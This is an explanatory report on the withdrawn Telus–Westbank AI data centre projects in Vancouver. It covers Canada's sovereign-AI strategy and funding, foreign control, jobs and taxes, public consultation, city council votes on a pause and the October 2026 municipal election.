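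Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, published *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 4 June 2026. The strategy cites an estimate that companies in Canada will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. The whole Telus plan would have supplied less than 3 per cent of that, and not until 2032.

ISED expects foreign companies to build much of the rest and welcomes their investment. Riehl (2026) reports in *Telus pulls out of two government-backed AI data centres in Vancouver* that Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft are already buying up space in Canadian data centres. So Canada will probably get plenty of data centres, but Canadians may control few of them.

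According to ISED, most small and medium-sized Canadian companies have no affordable way to rent AI computing in Canada. They pay foreign cloud companies instead, and their most sensitive data and designs are then outside Canadian jurisdiction. University researchers also train models on foreign systems. British Columbia has allowed hospitals to store personal information abroad since 2021, subject to a privacy assessment, but foreign courts may then be able to demand the records. Any of these customers could also lose access if a foreign government restricted the service.

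Useful medical AI doesn't always need a giant data centre. ISED's best example is CHARTWatch, a system at a Toronto hospital that warns staff when a patient is about to get much worse. A study found that unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26 per cent after the hospital started using it. It analyses measurements such as blood pressure and heart rate, which takes far less computing than training a large language model.

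ISED's figures also suggest that a shortage of computing isn't the main thing holding Canada back. Only 12 per cent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. Of those that didn't, 78 per cent couldn't see how it would benefit what they sell. ISED calls low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints". More GPUs would help companies that already build AI, but not businesses that see no use for it. Demand for computing could still grow fast if ISED gets close to its target of 60 per cent of businesses using AI by 2034.

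### What the federal government offered

The federal programme sought data centres of more than 100 MW that would serve "a broad spectrum of Canadian clients". According to ISED's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* (2026), the department preferred projects with a clear path to completion, Indigenous participation, low environmental impact and Canadian suppliers.

Successful applicants could sign a non-binding memorandum of understanding. The law firm Torys noted in *Canada promotes investment in sovereign, large‑scale AI data centres* (2026) that the government had given few details about how a memorandum would lead to support. In the application form for *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres*, ISED made companies bear their own costs and asked what they would do if federal money never came.

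Hemmadi says the government could help by buying computing for its own use or by paying for equipment and capacity through its Strategic Response Fund. The government has already awarded $240 million to Cohere, a Toronto AI company, to buy processing power at a new data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. The American company CoreWeave runs that data centre, so federal money for Canadian AI has gone to a foreign operator.

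Research Money's *Why sovereign AI must mean more than infrastructure* describes a $2 billion federal strategy for AI computing, with $700 million to help build data centres and $300 million for a fund that helps companies pay for computing. The 2025 federal budget proposed $925.6 million over five years for large public AI infrastructure, including some money the government had already set aside.

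*Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the June 2026 strategy adds $700 million to the fund that helps companies pay for computing and promises a public supercomputer by 2031. ISED was also finalising partnerships with companies that had proposed 850 MW of sovereign capacity by 2030 and up to 2.3 GW later. The 850 MW alone is more than five times the full Telus plan. Conservatives and independent experts told Global News that the strategy was "very short on details" (*5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*, 2026). Riehl reported in November that a later federal budget pledged to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 MW.

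None of this money appears to have gone to the Vancouver data centres. By May, the government had committed nothing to them, and Telus left before either side announced a deal. Telus could still benefit by selling computing at its other sites to companies whose bills the government helps pay.

Telus's exit also changes which project could qualify. The three sites cleared the 100 MW minimum only as a group. Kamloops, which Telus still plans to expand, is far too small on its own, but Westbank's two Vancouver buildings would together exceed the minimum. That may be why Westbank told BetaKit that its new partners were Canadian and "will meet sovereignty requirements".

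Federal support alone wouldn't be enough to build AI data centres in Canada. The magazine Policy Options (2026) argues that sovereign AI depends on the provinces, because they run the electricity systems. It suggests that the federal government offer money and long-term computing contracts in return for provincial commitments to supply power. In British Columbia, such a deal would have to fit with rules that ration electricity to data centres.

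### How Canadian would they be?

The consulting firm Deloitte defines AI sovereignty as keeping important systems under Canadian control and jurisdiction, even if some parts are foreign. ISED goes further and says the infrastructure shouldn't depend on platforms that a foreign government can restrict or withdraw. The Telus plan nearly met Deloitte's definition but fell well short of ISED's.

Telus and Westbank are both Canadian, and Telus buys its own chips. Its rival Bell instead rents its new AI data centres to "neoclouds", companies that install GPUs and rent them out. Two of Bell's tenants, CoreWeave and Cerebras, are American. A customer worried about foreign control would have good reason to prefer Telus.

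But Telus planned to use Nvidia GPUs, networking equipment and software in the buildings. Nvidia is American, and its most advanced chips are subject to US export controls. If the US government cut Canada off, the GPUs already in Vancouver would probably keep working, but Telus would struggle to replace or update them. No Canadian company could supply an alternative, because Canada makes almost no GPUs.

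Data kept in Canada can still be subject to American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid order can make companies under US jurisdiction hand over data they control, wherever they store it. An American company's data centre in Vancouver would offer limited protection. A Canadian operator is much safer, but Telus does business in the United States and files with the US securities regulator, so an American court might still claim some authority over it. Customers can reduce this risk by encrypting their data and keeping the keys themselves, although the data usually has to be decrypted before a model can work on it.

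It is also unclear how many customers would have been Canadian. Telus said it would serve Canadian businesses and institutions, but it also promoted Vancouver as a "strategic digital gateway to Asia-Pacific markets". On its application form, the federal government asked whether a Canadian-controlled organisation would own most of the project and whether all its data would stay in Canada. Applicants could answer no and explain why. The government may have planned to set firm limits in a later contract, but it hasn't published any for these sites.

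Some critics think companies are using the sovereignty argument to win public money. Harrison, quoted in Research Money's *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues*, blames much of the debate on companies lobbying for government contracts and subsidies. He also says federal funding is too small to build large-scale AI infrastructure. Anthropic raised $85 billion in one funding round, many times what the June strategy provides.

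Canada can still benefit without matching American spending. GoGeomatics' *The Sovereign Illusion* discusses a report that calls complete independence a "fiscal impossibility" and recommends managing dependence. Canada could keep its hospital records and government systems on Canadian-run computers while buying ordinary computing from abroad. That would take much less capacity than the full 5.5 gigawatts.

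It might also cause less trouble with the United States. According to the University of Georgia's *Canada’s new AI strategy is ambitious and the hard part starts now* (2026), the US trade office listed Canada's plan for a sovereign cloud as a trade concern that year because it could shut American companies out of government contracts.

### Jobs, taxes and who takes the loss

Emily Lowan, the BC Greens leader, called the data centres "another way for Big Tech to plunder our public assets" (Jäger, 2026, *Telus pulls out of AI data centre projects in Vancouver*). Supporters countered that the public would gain too. Telus promised more than 1,000 construction jobs, "hundreds" of skilled permanent jobs and about $9 billion in economic value.

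Telus didn't explain in its announcement how it calculated the $9 billion, or how many years the figure covers. Telus promised this value to British Columbia in the text, while Entwistle promised it to the Canadian economy. The figure is probably mostly spending. Bell's $50 billion plan in Saskatchewan would provide 1.2 gigawatts (Friesen, 2026, *Bell's Saskatchewan AI expansion rests on a memorandum*). At the same cost per megawatt, 150 MW would cost about $6.3 billion.

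Much of that money would leave the country. If each GPU cost $50,000, including its share of the networking equipment, 60,000 GPUs would cost $3 billion, and most of that would go to Nvidia and its suppliers. Nvidia would be paid even if Telus didn't find enough customers.

The data centres would create few permanent jobs for the electricity they use. If "hundreds" meant 500, the full plan would use 0.3 MW per job, about as much as 300 household microwaves running at once. The Mount Pleasant building alone could hold roughly 500 office workers, at 200 square feet each, but demand for offices in Vancouver has fallen, so the space might not fill. Vancity Lookout reported that city councillor Sean Orr also had doubts about the jobs and questioned whether new chips would quickly make the equipment obsolete.

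Neither Telus nor the city appears to have published an estimate of the tax revenue. Vancouver would collect property tax on the land and buildings but not on the servers inside. The province charges a 7 per cent sales tax on most equipment. Unless an exemption applied, it would collect about $210 million on $3 billion of GPUs, and more when the operator replaced them. Income tax would depend on profits, and companies can often deduct the cost of new equipment quickly, so early payments might be small.

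If demand for AI computing fell, private investors would bear most of the loss. Telus or its replacement would own expensive chips that lose value fast, while Westbank and its lenders would be left with buildings that are hard to repurpose. Telus planned to add capacity in stages as customers signed up, which would have limited its losses. BC Hydro's other customers could also have to pay for unneeded grid upgrades, depending on the terms of the connection.

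If the federal government signed a ten-year contract to buy computing, taxpayers would have to keep paying even if prices collapsed or the chips became outdated. The contract would also make it easier for the operator to borrow. Solomon acknowledged financial and policy risks but said Canada had to take "bold" steps, according to Tech Newsday's *Canada backs major TELUS AI data centre expansion in BC* (2026).

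Bell's expansion was still uncertain in September because it needed customers, power and approvals. Telus had growing debt, and its share price was down nearly 25 per cent in 2026. An anonymous source told The Globe and Mail that local opposition had made Telus reconsider the Vancouver projects, but the debt probably also made them harder to justify.

The protesters are right that private companies stood to make most of the direct profit. That is normal for a private investment, and it doesn't by itself show that the public would lose. The best way to protect the public is to charge the operator the full cost of its power and avoid guaranteeing its income.

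### Who got a say?

Critics had been complaining about the federal government's approach to AI for months before Telus announced its plan. In October 2025, the government gave the public 30 days to comment on a new AI strategy, which it called a "National Sprint". On 24 October, Fenwick McKelvey, a professor at Concordia University in Montreal, asked colleagues to sign a letter of protest. The letter asked the government to extend the deadline to February 2026 (McKelvey, 2025, *Public opposition to 30 AI Sprint / People's Consultation on AI*). More than 160 organisations and experts signed it.

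The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) complained that industry dominated the government's expert task force and that the survey questions put economic benefits ahead of harms. It also objected to the government's use of AI to assess the responses. ISED later also used AI to summarise companies' data centre proposals.

More than 11,300 people and organisations responded to the month-long consultation, according to Cultural Policy Hub, a research centre at OCAD University in Toronto. ISED says the responses shaped the strategy. In hindsight, speed was a poor reason for the short deadline, because the government didn't publish the strategy until June. It could have accepted comments until February and still had about four months to read them.

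Civil society groups ran their own People's Consultation on AI, which accepted submissions until 15 March 2026. People could send in anything from expert analysis to notes from a neighbourhood discussion, and the organisers promised to publish the submissions and share them with the government. The organisers were already critical of federal policy, so their consultation was no more neutral than the government's, but it did allow people to question whether Canada should adopt AI at all.

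Sophie Toupin, a professor at Université Laval in Quebec, made the connection to data centres directly in a statement for the launch. She said AI consumes large amounts of minerals, water and electricity, and that Canada can't claim sovereignty over it unless citizens take part in the decisions and can refuse. Her argument covers more of the case against the data centres than any recorded statement by the Vancouver marchers.

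The Vancouver case supports Anne Pasek's view that there is a "country-wide democratic gap". The federal government consulted on national policy before Telus had announced a site. It then assessed companies' proposals without a public hearing, and BC Hydro keeps bids for power confidential. The city consulted residents only about zoning, so no one asked them at any stage whether an AI data centre was a good use of the power and land.

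Ministers may also have misread the opposition. The technology writer Marx (2026) argued in *On AI Safety Concerns, Mark Carney Is Out of Step with Canadians* that they treated public reluctance as ignorance. The strategy partly supports this view, since it pairs low trust with low literacy and promises training for everyone. But ISED also promises new privacy and online safety laws, which suggests it does not think training alone is enough. In a poll the department cites, 36 per cent of Canadians thought AI was harmful to society and 34 per cent thought it was good.

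### Would a different site or design help?

Some protesters objected to these buildings, and others to AI itself. James Choi, a recent college graduate at the first march, objected to both. In The North Star's *Protesters oppose new data centres in Vancouver*, he says AI will "eliminate the entry-level positions" and widen the gap between rich and poor. He also worries about constant noise in Mount Pleasant, the only one of these problems that a better location would solve.

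| Objection | Would another site help? | Would another design help? | What else could help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and heat near homes | Yes | Partly | Limits in the permit |
| Use of scarce city land | Yes | Only if it were smaller | Zoning rules |
| Use of drinking water | Yes, if supplies were ample | Yes | Limits on water use |
| Demand for BC Hydro's power | Only outside the province | Slightly | Rationing and higher prices |
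| Copying artists' work | No | No | Copyright law and licences |
| Loss of jobs | No | No | Union contracts and labour law |
| Surveillance | No | No | Privacy law and limits on customers |

Mayor Ken Sim said that future AI applications would need very fast connections that "only urban infrastructure can deliver". This is a weak reason to build in Vancouver. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip to Kamloops takes about four milliseconds. Chatbots usually take much longer than that to start answering, and training a model doesn't require a nearby data centre. A few uses, such as controlling robots remotely, might benefit from being closer.

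Waste heat is a better reason to build near homes, since a remote data centre has few to warm. Moving to an industrial site would spare the neighbours but might lose the plan's main environmental benefit. An industrial site close to an existing heat network could spare the neighbours and still put the heat to use, if the operator could get enough power there.

Hundreds of people marched in Montreal on 16 September to protest against the spread of AI across Canada. The Link's *Hundreds protest AI expansion outside Montreal’s ALL IN summit* reports that they targeted an AI industry conference. Changing a data centre's site would not satisfy these protesters, and many of Vancouver's marchers shared their aversion to the technology.

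Workers can act on these concerns more directly by bargaining over their contracts. But the day before the October march, *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) reported unions' complaints that employers were refusing to include protections against AI. ISED says wider use of AI could create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031. It also promises up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and placements for young people, but half of those would come through student placements and a summer jobs programme. These placements and summer jobs might help someone like Choi get a start, but they don't guarantee a permanent job afterwards.

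ISED offers a $50 million programme to help creators use AI "on their own terms". This is little use to illustrators who want payment for copied work or don't want to use AI at all. The government could do more through its own purchases. If it buys computing from Westbank's new partner, it could require other customers in the building to train their models only on licensed work. The programme's published criteria don't include this requirement.

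## What did City Council and the October election do about the demand for a pause?

In July 2026, three months before the city election, Vancouver's council voted down a limited version of the pause that the protesters wanted. A month after the election, a new council unanimously approved a similar plan, but it still hasn't passed a moratorium.

### What a city can pause

A city pauses data centres by withholding permission to use land for them. Vancouver's council had much more power to do this in Mount Pleasant than downtown.

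The existing zoning at 111 East 5th Avenue doesn't allow data centres, and no owner has a right to a rezoning. Council could refuse Westbank's application or not schedule a vote on it. According to the City of Vancouver staff report, councillors would have no obligation to enact the new by-law even if they approved the application after a public hearing.

Data storage has been a permitted use of the downtown site since February 2024, and city officials normally issue the permits. Under the Vancouver Charter, the provincial law that sets the city's powers, council can withhold a permit for 30 days, and then for another 60, if the project conflicts with a zoning change the city is preparing. If council hasn't adopted the change by then, the owner is entitled to compensation. Ninety days is very little time to write rules on water, noise and power. Council could also remove data storage from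 the permitted uses, and the Charter generally shields the city from compensation claims over zoning changes, but that would ban data storage on the site rather than pause it.

A pause on rezonings alone would also miss some projects. In her July motion, Councillor Lucy Maloney pointed to 175 West Cordova Street, which its owner was already converting into an AI data centre under a development permit.

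Ontario's cities have a stronger tool, the interim control by-law, which freezes chosen land uses for up to a year, extendable to two, while the city studies them. Hamilton's council considered one for AI data centres on 15 July, the same day Vancouver's council debated Maloney's motion. The Public Record's *Hamilton City Council votes today on AI data centre bylaw* (2026) reported 305 written submissions and 50 to 75 opponents of data centres in the public gallery. Council turned the by-law down. A local campaign group had already warned, in Environment Hamilton's *Next steps fighting AI data centres in Hamilton* (2026), that the provincial or federal government could overrule the city even if council agreed to a pause. British Columbia could do the same to Vancouver by changing the Charter.

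Vancouver also has no authority outside its boundaries, so it can't stop Telus from expanding in Kamloops or Westbank's next partner from building in a suburb. It doesn't decide who gets BC Hydro's power either.

### The July motion

Maloney, of the centre-left city party OneCity, introduced the motion, and Orr, of COPE, seconded it. Daily Hive's *Vancouver councillor wants to pump the brakes on AI data centres* described the motion as a pause on considering large new data centres until the city had a way to assess their risks.

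The text was more modest and mostly called for staff to report back on possible rules, including the independent assessments and yearly disclosure of water use that Maloney wanted. The assessments would also have covered emissions, air pollution, noise, heat, and how many jobs a data centre would create compared with other industrial uses of the land. Staff would have reviewed noise complaints around existing data centres, considered whether the noise by-law dealt properly with a constant low hum, and looked at ways to enforce developers' promises, such as a special business licence.

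Only the last part resembled a pause. Council would not have scheduled a decision on the Mount Pleasant rezoning until staff had reported on the assessments, enforcement and public benefits. Staff would only have suggested ways to make the downtown building comply before it got its permits. Other data centres could have gone ahead in the meantime, so this was much less than the moratorium COPE wanted.

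Maloney had good reason to ask about public benefits. City staff expected Westbank to pay no development levies for the Mount Pleasant conversion because, by Westbank's figures, the conversion added no floor area. Staff thought those figures were too low, so the city might eventually have collected some levies, but nobody had proposed a payment for the building's effects on its neighbours.

Her evidence was weaker. Much of it came from the United States, including a report by Virginia's legislative auditors on how few jobs data centres create once they are built. Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres, so its experience is a better guide to jobs per data centre than to how much noise or grid strain Vancouver should expect.

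Twenty-one people spoke to councillors about the motion, all in favour, according to the City of Vancouver's *Standing Committee on City Finance and Services Meeting Minutes* (2026). A similar number, 22, spoke the same day for a plan to protect artists' studios.

The minutes list the votes against the motion but not the reasons. Opponents could reasonably have argued that staff already consider noise and cooling when they review permits, and that delaying one project might discourage other investors. But the existing process doesn't require an independent assessment or yearly disclosure, and asking for a report would have committed the city to little beyond the delay in Mount Pleasant.

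Another vote that day gives some idea of the majority's priorities. Council passed a motion by Mike Klassen, a councillor from Mayor Ken Sim's party, ABC Vancouver, for the city to explore building a flagship innovation hub to attract technology companies. Only Maloney and Orr opposed it. Dellplain (2026), in *Vancouver’s AI Data Centre Divide Deepens*, saw the two motions as a sign that councillors disagreed about the city's technological future. Maloney said it was "not anti-business or anti-tech" to ask staff for recommendations on regulation. She told Dellplain she opposed the hub because the industry was already well financed and the city's budget was tight.

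News reports said council rejected Maloney's motion 7–3, and the minutes support this, naming seven opponents: Sim, Klassen, Lisa Dominato, Sarah Kirby-Yung, Peter Meiszner, Brian Montague and Lenny Zhou. All seven were elected with ABC in 2022. Pete Fry of the Vancouver Greens, who became mayor three months later, was absent. That leaves Maloney, Orr and Rebecca Bligh, a former ABC councillor, as the three in favour. Fry's vote would not have changed the outcome.

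### Why the Mount Pleasant rezoning went back to staff

The day before that vote, council had sent the Mount Pleasant rezoning to a public hearing set for 23 July. The law didn't require a hearing, because the proposal fitted the city's official development plan. Staff recommended one anyway "because of the extent of public input received", which came to about 579 submissions, some supportive.

Opponents kept writing after council set the date. The City of Vancouver (2026) received a 33-page file's worth of letters against the rezoning between 14 and 20 July. One writer worked in the building next door but couldn't vote in Vancouver because they lived in Burnaby, a neighbouring city.

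On 21 July, two days before the hearing, Dominato introduced an urgent motion to reschedule it. Councillors instead voted unanimously to reverse their decision to hold one, according to Daily Hive's *Telus-Westbank AI data centre decision punted until after Vancouver election*. The application went back to staff, and council would not vote on it before the election.

Campaigners treated this as a win. Solomon Yi-Kieran, the COPE candidate, told Fishman that "it shows that turning out works". Emily Lowan, the BC Greens leader, said it showed a "hunger for community consultation". Orr, who sided with the campaigners, said the public had succeeded in delaying the hearing, but "it really came down to fortunate timing". Council hadn't sat during the football World Cup, which Vancouver co-hosted in June and July, so it had unusually many applications to get through before August. Several of them,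 including this one, had long lists of speakers.

City records support Orr's account of the backlog. The City of Vancouver's *Council agenda* (2026) for the meeting that began on 14 July lists 28 reports, five applications to send to public hearings and 37 by-laws. Councillors needed a second day to finish the third report and a third day to continue with the rest. They also added meetings, including one on a Saturday, and cancelled others to make room. In the City of Vancouver's *Council Meeting Minutes* (2026), they cited an "extraordinarily high number of agenda items" and said the scheduled meetings fell well short of the time they needed. A City of Vancouver summary lists the Mount Pleasant site as item six for the evening of 23 July.

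But the backlog only partly explains why councillors dropped this item. The number of opponents made it an obvious one to drop, because a hearing with a long list of speakers takes more time. Opponents also helped bring about the hearing. If hardly anyone had written in, staff might not have recommended one, and council could have approved the rezoning at an ordinary meeting in July. The campaigners therefore deserve more credit than Orr gave them, although the same crowd might not have delayed the decision in a quieter month.

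The election may also help explain why the vote to postpone the decision was unanimous. The delay spared ABC's councillors a vote on an unpopular project just before the campaign, and gave the project's opponents more time to organise.

### Where the parties stood before the election

LaRocque, who started No AI Vancouver, told Fishman that the delay had turned data centres into an election issue. In July, *‘We Want a Role’* (Phan Nay, 2026) reported a council candidate's prediction that data centres could be a top concern. In August, *Where Do Vancouver Parties Stand on AI?* (Hyslop, 2026) called data centres and pupils' chatbot accounts "hot election topics".

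COPE had the clearest position. Yi-Kieran said it was the first party to call for a moratorium, and its petition had almost reached its goal of 10,000 signatures by late August. Jäger reported that COPE repeated the demand on 10 September and also called for regulating the use of AI at city hall and in schools. This connected the two data centres to parents' worries about chatbots in classrooms.

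OneCity wanted rules first, as Maloney had proposed. ABC's record suggests it did not, since Sim had spoken in support of the Telus plan and the party's councillors had voted against Maloney's motion. Fry's position is less clear because he was absent from that vote. Lowan's call for a moratorium didn't commit Fry to one, because the Vancouver Greens and the BC Greens are separate organisations.

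British Columbia also held a provincial election that month, so voters heard arguments about data centres in two campaigns at once. The governing New Democratic Party (NDP) proposed its own data centre policies. Lowan replied that they didn't go far enough and that the public must have a role in deciding which projects go ahead, according to The Canadian Press' *BC Greens say public must have a say* (2026). Lowan's party had already promised to block new data centres until the province had tougher rules.

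### The result on 17 October

Hett reported in *'David and Goliath'* that Fry won the mayor's race with nearly 100,000 votes to just over 67,000 for Sim, and that every Green candidate for council, the park board and the school board also won.

All of COPE's candidates won too, according to Daily Hive's *'Make politics fun again'*. Orr received more than 83,000 votes, the most ever for a Vancouver councillor. Yi-Kieran, Chloe Leslie and Devani Singh joined him on council. Stephanie Allen, COPE's candidate for mayor in the summer, had evidently left that race by election day. Orr said that COPE's winners included the youngest council candidate ever elected and the first person from one of the host nations, the Musqueam, Squamish and Tsleil-Waututh, to win a city office.

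COPE, the Greens and OneCity together now have what Daily Hive called a left-wing and progressive supermajority. That is good news for supporters of a pause but doesn't guarantee a moratorium. COPE has four of the 11 votes on council, including the mayor's, and needs at least two more for a majority. Fry had promised to be a moderate mayor.

### Did the protests move votes?

The campaign managers mostly gave other reasons for the result. Shawn Vulliez, who ran COPE's campaign, said that "Evict Ken Sim" was "the ballot question this election". COPE designed its first buttons with that slogan in the summer of 2024, almost two years before Telus announced its plan, and has since given away 15,000 to 20,000 of them. Khadoni Pitt Chambers, the Greens' campaign manager, credited volunteers and a cheerful message about the city. The Greens presented Fry as an "antidote" to budget cuts, frozen property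 taxes and layoffs of city staff. Stewart Prest, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, told Hett that the Greens had "a very effective ground game", or in-person outreach to voters.

Campaign managers have an interest in crediting their own work. COPE used data centres against Sim, hosting its petition against them on its "Evict Ken Sim" website, so the issue was probably one of many ways to tell voters that the mayor sided with developers and large companies. The issue's effect would be hard to separate from general dislike of Sim.

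That dislike also predates the protests. Orr and Maloney beat Sim's party, ABC, for both open seats in a by-election in April 2025, 13 months before the Telus announcement.

The organised opposition was too small to decide the mayor's race alone. Sim lost to Fry by a little over 30,000 votes. Even if everyone who signed COPE's petition had lived in the city and switched from Sim to Fry, the gap would have changed by less than 20,000, and most signers probably opposed Sim already. Data centres may have influenced people who never signed, but Fry would very likely have won without the issue.

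More people seem to have voted than in 2022. Fry and Sim together received about 167,000 votes, almost as many as all the candidates for mayor received that year, and any votes for other candidates would add to that. Sim's total fell by about a fifth. Higher turnout fits the idea that angry residents came out to vote, but it doesn't show what they were angry about. Housing costs affect far more people in Vancouver than two proposed buildings do. Sim campaigned on affordability and public safety, promising a property tax freeze and a public vote on stronger laws against open drug use.

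Polls don't settle the question either, because no pollster appears to have asked Vancouver voters whether data centres affected their choice. Daily Hive reported over the summer that most British Columbians felt AI put the "human touch" at risk and didn't trust it to avoid discrimination. Federal government figures show Canadians almost evenly split on whether AI is good or harmful. These polls measure views on AI in general, and someone can distrust AI without choosing a mayor because of it.

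Results from polling stations near the two sites wouldn't help much. Vancouver residents can vote at any station in the city, so the results don't show how people living nearby voted. Pitt Chambers also listed Mount Pleasant among the areas where the Greens were already strong. A survey that asked the same people about their vote before May and after October could have measured a change, but nobody seems to have run one.

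The protests probably had more influence on candidates than on the overall result. They gave COPE and OneCity a popular issue and a ready audience, and helped make sure the next council would have to deal with it.

### What has changed since the election

Telus confirmed on 13 November, four weeks after the vote, that it was leaving both Vancouver projects, but gave no reason. Galea and Castaldo's anonymous source blamed local opposition, and the two also describe a change of strategy. Under Darren Entwistle, who retired as chief executive in June, Telus had planned to buy the chips itself. His successor, Victor Dodig, has been selling assets and has cut the dividend. Dodig still wants Telus to grow in AI, but with more emphasis on its fibre network. The company is also considering data centre "shells", buildings with a power supply but no computing equipment inside.

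Dodig might therefore have left the Vancouver projects even if there had been no protests. But the July delay had already made it impossible to open the Mount Pleasant building on time, and the new council was about to consider stricter rules. Telus is still expanding in Kamloops, where it already has a building and hasn't faced protests on the same scale. Opposition in Vancouver was probably one of several reasons to leave.

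Lowan celebrated the decision and said that thousands of people had taken to the streets since May. That figure is plausible for all the protests combined, but it isn't evidence that thousands marched on any one day.

On 18 November, council unanimously approved a revised version of Maloney's motion that is stronger than the one she proposed in July. Staff must now "urgently develop" a requirement for independent assessments, rather than report on how the city might impose one. Once the requirement is in place, developers will have to commission an assessment before the rezoning or permit process can begin (Jäger, 2026, *Vancouver city council votes unanimously to 'address the risks'*).

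Yi-Kieran added an instruction to define AI data centres separately from ordinary data storage. This addresses the vagueness of "bulk data storage", the term councillors approved for the downtown site in 2023.

Not everyone who addressed council wanted fewer data centres. Kris Krüg, who runs the BC AI Ecosystem Association, an industry group, said that people's concerns and the possibilities were both legitimate. He proposed two tests for any new project: "is the harm acceptable and does the public share in the returns". He argued for locally owned computing as an alternative to depending on Silicon Valley. His tests resemble the conditions that No AI Vancouver set in July for ending a pause.

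The new requirement isn't a moratorium, however, because councillors can still approve a building after an unfavourable assessment. It is also unclear how the city will treat applications that arrive before staff finish the rules. Council can wait in Mount Pleasant, but it has less control over the timing downtown.

The province has done less. Jäger reported that Lowan wants a moratorium until the new Conservative government brings in public hearings for every major data centre and protections for water, the power grid and household bills. Premier Lorne Doerkson's government doesn't appear to have responded with new rules, so the main provincial control is still the limits on power for data centres that it inherited from the NDP.

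The table shows where the three sites stood in early December 2026.

| Site | Who is behind it | Permission from the city | Latest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 East 5th Avenue, Mount Pleasant | Westbank and an unnamed partner | Rezoning application back with staff since July | No new opening date |
| 150 West Georgia Street, downtown | Westbank and an unnamed partner | Data storage allowed since 2024; no application for the new building as of July | No new opening date |
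| Kamloops | Telus | Outside Vancouver's control | 20 MW by the end of 2028 |

Telus is also looking for partners and sites elsewhere in British Columbia, according to Daily Hive's *Telus no longer a partner*. Galea and Castaldo's source said the company remained open to opportunities at the two Vancouver sites. Telus had secured 85 MW from BC Hydro for its first phase, far more than the Kamloops expansion needs, and it is unclear who will get the rest.

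Westbank says it is going ahead, but it will need money as well as permission. Daily Hive reports that a court has appointed a receiver to take control of another of Westbank's downtown sites. Allied Properties, which lent Westbank money for the West Georgia Street project, has debts of $4 billion and is unsure about its loans to Westbank.
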